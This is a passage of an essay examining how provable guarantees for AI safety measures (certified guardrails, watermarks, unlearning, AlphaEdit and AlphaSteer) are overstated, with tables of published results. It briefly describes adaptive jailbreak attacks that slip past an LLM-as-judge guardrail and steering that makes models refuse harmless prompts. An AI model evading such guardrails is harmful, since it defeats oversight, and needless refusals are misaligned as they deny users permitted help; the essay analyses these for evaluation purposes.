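*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems that coordinate data across several machines and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. Most of the bugs were in the code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. The rest were in the specifications and the verification tools, and none were in the verified protocols.

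Both studies suggest checking whether the running system satisfies the proof's assumptions before rechecking the proof. For a certificate, this means checking the number format and the order of operations on the deployed hardware. For private statistics, the parts to check include the noise generator. For a watermark, they include the hash function and the code that stores used contexts.

The comparison with CompCert probably makes most AI safety measures look better verified than they are. CompCert's proof covers most of the compiler's actual code. The proofs for smoothing and watermarks are usually mathematical arguments on paper that don't cover any of the code, so the whole program needs testing.

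## State the guarantee so that it matches the proof

A claim about a safety measure often goes wrong between the theorem and the abstract or product page, when somebody drops a condition. A standard form helps, because an empty field is easier to notice than a missing clause. The answers to the five questions for any claim fill its first six fields, and the seventh records measured costs:

1. The property that stays the same, and the baseline for the comparison.
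2. The randomness that the guarantee averages over, such as a key, added noise or a calibration sample.
3. The number of uses it covers.
4. Who observes the system, and whether they may adapt to what they see.
5. Each premise about the real world, with the test that supports it. SmoothLLM's premise that attack strings are fragile belongs here.
6. Numerical assumptions, such as the number format and the source of the random numbers.
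7. Costs that somebody measured outside the theorem.

A reader can find the guaranteed property, what it is averaged over, the number of uses covered and the assumed observer in the theorem. Checking the premises requires data, checking the numerical assumptions requires reading the code, and measuring harmful side effects requires experiments. If nobody has done one of these checks, the field for it should read "not tested".

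### Three published claims, rewritten

Hu and colleagues write that watermarking "does not affect the performance of the generated text in any downstream tasks". Carlini and colleagues put "Adversarial Robustness for Free!" in the title of their paper on smoothing. Kuo and colleagues call theirs "Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale", which at least specifies the data the claim covers.

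| Field | Watermark (Hu) | Smoothing (Carlini) | Unlearning (Kuo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property and baseline | Average score of an answer, compared with the unwatermarked model | Decision on an altered image, compared with the smoothed classifier's decision on the original | Merged weights, compared with a merge of the remaining users' changes using the same random seeds |
| Averaged over | Random keys | Noise, with 99.9% confidence per certificate | Nothing |
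| Uses | One answer, or more while the record of used contexts lasts | One image per certificate | Any number of deletions |
| Observer | Anyone without the key, with the prompt fixed in advance | An attacker who knows the whole model | None |
| Premises | None if the record is complete | Attackers make changes of small Euclidean size | The pretraining data did not include the deleted data |
| Numerical assumptions | A SHA-256 hash acts like a random draw | Exact arithmetic and ideal noise | Retraining reproduces the first run, and subtraction leaves no rounding error |
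| Costs outside the theorem | Scores on particular prompts shift under a fixed key | Accuracy on clean images falls from 88.6% to 82.8%, with thousands of runs per image | For 500 users, at least 12 times the training steps and storage for about 17 models |

The watermark claim could then read: "For any rule that scores one answer at a time, the average score over random keys is the same as without the watermark. With a single key, scores on a particular prompt can change, and repeated answers may be more alike." The definition behind the original sentence appears in the paper's next section, so the only problem is that the introduction makes the claim before the reader has the definition.

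For smoothing, the statement could read, "Without any new training, at least 71% of test images keep their correct label under any change of Euclidean size up to 0.5. Accuracy on unaltered images falls by about 6 points, and each certificate takes thousands of runs."

A guarantee for unlearning could read, "After a deletion, the fine-tuned weights are the ones that the remaining users' data would have produced with the same random seeds. This does not cover the pretrained model or anyone who kept the old version." With the same seeds, every remaining user contributes the same change whatever the others delete, so the equality holds even if people choose deletions after seeing the model. Equality with a fresh run on new seeds would require deletion requests that don't depend on the published model.

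### A guarantee that lists what voids it

Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) fill in nearly the whole form in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*. Their guardrail is a general-purpose language model that reads a request or an answer and either blocks it or lets it through. The owner controls it with a system prompt, a standing instruction that describes what to block. They aim to find a prompt with which the guardrail misses at most a chosen share α of attacks and lets through as many harmless inputs as possible.

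The simpler of their two methods works as follows:

1. Software writes 20 candidate prompts using training data only.
2. It runs each candidate on a separate set of labelled attacks and counts the misses.
3. From each count, it calculates an upper bound on the true miss rate. It divides the allowed probability of error by 20, because it tests 20 candidates.
4. Among the candidates whose bound is at most α, it picks the one that passes the most harmless inputs. If there are none, it returns nothing.

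Suppose α and the allowed probability of error are both 10%, which leaves 0.5% for each candidate. With 200 labelled attacks, a candidate can be certified only if it misses at most 9 of them, or 4.5%. With fewer than 51 attacks, even a candidate that misses none can't be certified.

Their second method rewrites prompts in response to earlier certification results. This would normally invalidate the bound, for the same reason that adaptive deletion requests undermine SISA. The method avoids the problem by giving the search only coarse answers from the certification data and stopping it when a budget runs out. The guarantee therefore still holds when the developer adapts the prompts, but it doesn't cover attackers who adapt.

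Jawad and colleagues warn in their limitations section that the certificate may fail if the mix of attacks, the users or the judge model changes, and that it does not cover adaptive attackers. They also tested one adaptive attack, in which the attacker tries up to 100 variations of a request and needs only one to get through. A prompt certified at 10% missed no more than 7% of these attacks, while prompts from two ordinary optimizers missed 80%. They present this result as a diagnostic, not as part of the guarantee.

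On held-out data, every certified prompt stayed within its limit. This confirms that the procedure works when the premise is true, but it doesn't test the premise, because the held-out data came from a random split of the same datasets. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the second method's prompt let through 58% of harmless inputs in one prompt-injection dataset when α was 10%, compared with 86% when α was 30%. The simpler method found no certifiable prompt in 4 of 12 settings.

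The second part of the theorem, on harmless inputs, compares the chosen prompt with the best certified candidate, though readers could easily think the baseline is having no guardrail. The bound is also loose. With 20 candidates, 200 harmless examples and a 10% probability of error, the chosen prompt's pass rate on harmless inputs could be 24 percentage points lower than the best certified candidate's. The phrase "statistically guaranteed risk control" appears in the introduction, several pages before the conditions, so a buyer who stops reading early would still miss them.

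### Changes confined to unused directions

Model editing corrects a fact in a language model by changing a few weights. Researchers treat certain weight matrices W as lookup tables that take in a vector k, the key, and return the vector Wk, the value. The key might represent "The latest Olympic Games were held in" and the value "Paris". An edit adds a matrix Δ to W so that a chosen key produces a new value. Any other key k₀ now produces Wk₀ + Δk₀, so the old fact stored under k₀ is preserved if Δk₀ is zero.

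Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, guarantee this by restricting edits to directions that the preserved keys don't use, known as their null space. Let K₀ be the matrix of preserved keys and P the projection onto the null space, so that PK₀ = 0. If every edit has the form ΔP, then

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

Suppose keys have three coordinates and every preserved key has a zero in the third. The editor may then change only the weights that multiply the third coordinate. If the new fact's key is (1, 2, 0.5) and an output should rise by 3, the weight on the third coordinate has to rise by 6. For each preserved key, that 6 is multiplied by zero, so the output does not change.

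*AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to refusals. Activation steering adds a vector to a model's activation (its internal state) while it runs. A vector that makes the model refuse harmful requests tends to make it refuse harmless ones too. AlphaSteer instead adds Δh, the product of a matrix Δ and the current activation h. It fits Δ so that Δh points towards refusal for harmful prompts, and uses the projection to make Δh zero for a sample of harmless ones.

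### What the sample and the cut-off leave out

Nobody can list every fact a model stores, so Fang and colleagues estimate the preserved keys from 100,000 facts taken from Wikipedia. They calculate the eigenvalues of K₀K₀ᵀ, which measure how strongly the sampled keys use each direction. Since eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero in practice, they treat every direction with an eigenvalue of at most 0.01 as unused. Sheng and colleagues use activations from about 14,000 harmless prompts and typically treat the least-used 60% of directions as unused.

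With a cut-off, PK₀ is no longer zero and the theorem becomes an inequality. If every retained direction has an eigenvalue of at most τ, then

‖ΔPK₀‖² ≤ τ‖ΔP‖²

The left side is the total squared change to the sampled outputs, and ‖ΔP‖² is the squared size of the edit. An exact null space protects old facts from an edit of any size, but this bound grows with the edit. In the example, suppose one preserved key really has 0.01 in its third coordinate. One edit moves its output by 0.06, and fifty similar edits move it by 3, as much as the intended change to the new fact.

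The inequality also covers only the keys in the sample. A whole prompt is safe only if every token in it produces a key that the edit doesn't affect. Facts inserted by earlier edits have even weaker protection. Fang and colleagues say that these also remain unaffected, but their method only adds a penalty for disturbing them, which reduces interference but doesn't rule it out.

Sheng and colleagues measured how the sample size and the cut-off affect usefulness. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average of four usefulness scores was 67.1 without steering and 67.3 with their standard settings. It fell to 52.9 when they used 3,000 harmless prompts instead of 14,000, and to 42.1 when they treated 99% of directions as unused. *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that small samples also reduced usefulness in models that take images as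 well as text, but only slightly.

The method did well in a test on an unfamiliar subject. Sheng and colleagues removed all mathematics from the harmless sample and then gave three models mathematics problems. The largest drop in accuracy, compared with using the full sample, was from 95% to 91% on 100 questions, which could easily be chance. The remaining prompts still covered an average of 92% of the squared length of the mathematics activations, compared with 97% for the full sample, so activations on a new topic can lie mostly in familiar directions.

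### After thousands of edits

Fang and colleagues tested AlphaEdit on CounterFact, a dataset that inserts false facts and then asks about related subjects whose answers should stay the same. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit*, repeated the test and continued to 10,000 edits. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

| Edits and method | Model prefers the inserted fact | Model prefers the true answer on related subjects |
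|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 89.5% |
| 2,000, MEMIT (no projection) | 65.7% | 51.6% |
| 2,000, AlphaEdit (Fang and colleagues) | 98.9% | 67.9% |
| 2,000, AlphaEdit (Suresh and Hariharan) | 99.3% | 69.0% |
| 5,000, AlphaEdit | 49.0% | 49.5% |
| 10,000, AlphaEdit | 69.4% | 52.9% |

The projection helps. At 2,000 edits, AlphaEdit beats MEMIT on both measures, and its scores on general language tasks held steady up to 3,000 edits, by which point the older methods' scores had collapsed. But in the original study, scores on related facts were already 22 points worse at 2,000 edits. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the related facts need not be in the sample, but it would surprise a reader who took "preserved knowledge" to mean everything else the model knows.

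Both measures compare two possible answers, so a broken model that chose at random would score about 50%. Llama 3 scored about that after 5,000 edits. Three other models also fell to about 48% or 49% on inserted facts by then, but one of them, GPT-J, was back at 97.8% after 10,000. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether GPT-J recovered or the evaluation was faulty. Their tests of general ability also point to decline. Llama 3's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 by 10,000 edits, and its ability to tell unsafe requests from harmless ones dropped sharply after about 5,000.

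*BetaEdit* (2026) measured the change in outputs for preserved keys, which the theorem sets to zero. The change was above zero, grew with the number of edits and was often larger than for MEMIT, which has no such guarantee. *BetaEdit* and *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) both attribute this to the null space being approximate. *EvoEdit* (2025), which proposes a competing method, describes a second problem. Earlier edits gradually fill the unused directions, so the penalty that protects those edits leaves less and less room for new ones. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) found that the most important directions of the weight matrix had rotated far from their original positions after 10,000 edits, as general abilities collapsed.

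AlphaEdit's results also depend on the model. It worked well on Qwen2.5-3B but inserted almost no facts into Phi-3. On Gemma 2, it inserted fewer than half and eliminated nearly all correct answers to unrelated questions in a second dataset. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that Gemma's extra normalisation step, which rescales the edited layer's output, invalidates the mathematics. That could explain why many new facts weren't inserted, but not the damage to old ones, because an unchanged output would still be the same after rescaling. The approximate null space or a software fault is a more likely cause of that damage.

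### Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones

In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) tested AlphaSteer where a mistake is most likely. For each of four models, they took 50 harmful prompts that the model had answered. For each prompt, they then generated ten similar but harmless ones, half with the same structure and half with the same alarming words.

| Model | Harmless neighbours answered, no steering | With AlphaSteer | Change in MMLU score |
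|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6% | 94.2% | −4.9 points |
| Mistral-7B | 99.2% | 95.8% | −10.3 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.1% | 73.8% | −2.5 points |
| Gemma-3-4B | 98.8% | 94.8% | −10.2 points |

Llama lost 23 points on harmless neighbours and little on MMLU. Mistral and Gemma showed the opposite pattern, so neither test could replace the other. In the original study, the same Llama model lost only 1.2 points on harmless questions with alarming words. Canesse and colleagues also found little loss on shared words. Most of the damage was on prompts structured like harmful requests.

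One possible reason is that the harmless sample was mostly ordinary instructions and questions. Multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples, as in this MMLU test, may produce activations outside the sampled directions, which the theorem doesn't cover. The settings may also have contributed, since Canesse and colleagues tuned the methods themselves. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) also reports a poor trade-off for AlphaSteer on MMLU, especially on Qwen 2.5 7B, but it proposes a rival method.

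The observer field was empty for AlphaEdit until *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) considered an attacker who has the change in the weights and the projection P. It proved that, under stated assumptions, this attacker can identify exactly which subjects the provider edited. Someone who compares the weights before and after an edit could therefore learn what the provider wanted to correct, much as in the attacks on exact unlearning.

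AlphaEdit's abstract claims a proof that the output "remains unchanged when queried about the preserved knowledge". The evidence supports a narrower claim, such as, "Edits change the model's outputs on 100,000 sampled facts only slightly, and the change grows with the size of the edits. In tests on three models, 2,000 edits lowered accuracy on related facts by 8 to 22 points, and performance became unreliable by 5,000 edits." AlphaSteer could say, "Steering has little effect on prompts whose activations resemble those of the harmless sample. On other harmless prompts it may cause refusals or errors. In one test, Llama's answer rate on prompts that resembled harmful ones was 23 points lower with steering."

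### The dispute over "provable security"

Cryptographers have argued about this kind of wording for two decades. They call a scheme "provably secure" if anyone who breaks it could use the same method to solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is hard. In *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2007), Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes objected that the phrase misleads people outside the field. It suggests certainty, but the proof depends on an unproven belief that the problem is hard and on a definition of attack that may leave out real attacks.

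The proof may also be too loose to rule out an attack. If it turns an attack of 2⁶⁰ steps into a solution of the hard problem in 2¹²⁰ steps, but the best known solution takes only 2¹⁰⁰, then the attack would not yield a faster solution. The proof would therefore give no reason to think the attack is impossible.

One of their main examples was OAEP, a way of preparing messages for RSA encryption. Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway published it in 1994 with a security proof, and it became part of industry standards. In 2001, Victor Shoup showed that the proof did not establish security against adaptive attackers, who can request decryptions of other messages after seeing the encrypted message they want to read. Other researchers soon proved that OAEP with RSA does resist such attackers, but with a looser bound.

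Defenders of the field draw the opposite lesson from such cases. In their textbook *Introduction to Modern Cryptography*, Jonathan Katz and Yehuda Lindell acknowledge that a proof is always relative to a definition and an assumption, and that a proven scheme may fail in practice. They argue that critics therefore know where to look. Shoup could find the gap because the definition of an adaptive attack and the steps of the proof were both in print, whereas he would have had nothing to check if the scheme had been supported only by its designer's confidence.

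The reply is a convincing defence of proofs, and AlphaEdit supports it. *BetaEdit* could measure the failure directly because the theorem specified a quantity that should be zero. But the reply doesn't defend the label "provably secure". Most users read only the label, not the precise definitions behind it, and for about seven years those who relied on it had no way of knowing that adaptive attackers were a separate case.

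### A version short enough to use

One objection to a seven-field form is that nobody will read it. A product page has room for one line, and readers may miss the important condition in a long list just as they would if it were left out. The form may also put developers who state their limits at a disadvantage to competitors who write "no impact on quality".

Auditors and engineers still need the full form so that they know what to test. Everyone else needs one sentence that is true by itself, which can follow this pattern: "Compared with [baseline], [property] stays the same for [number of uses] against [observer], provided that [the condition most likely to fail], and the worst effect measured in tests was [effect and size]."

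The guarantee for the certified guardrail would then be "With 90% confidence, this guardrail misses at most 10% of attacks like those in our sample, but attackers who adapt may get through more often. It blocked 42% of harmless inputs in one test." The guarantee for a distribution-preserving watermark would be "Each answer is as good on average as without the watermark, but if you ask the same question several times, the answers may be more alike."

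The condition most likely to fail depends on the reader. A one-sentence guarantee should mention rounding errors to a buyer who gets a network's weights from a stranger, but for a company that trained the network itself, they can be left to the full statement. With a watermarked model, the warning about repeated answers matters to a laboratory that samples a thousand candidate molecules from one prompt, but not to someone who uses the model for single emails.
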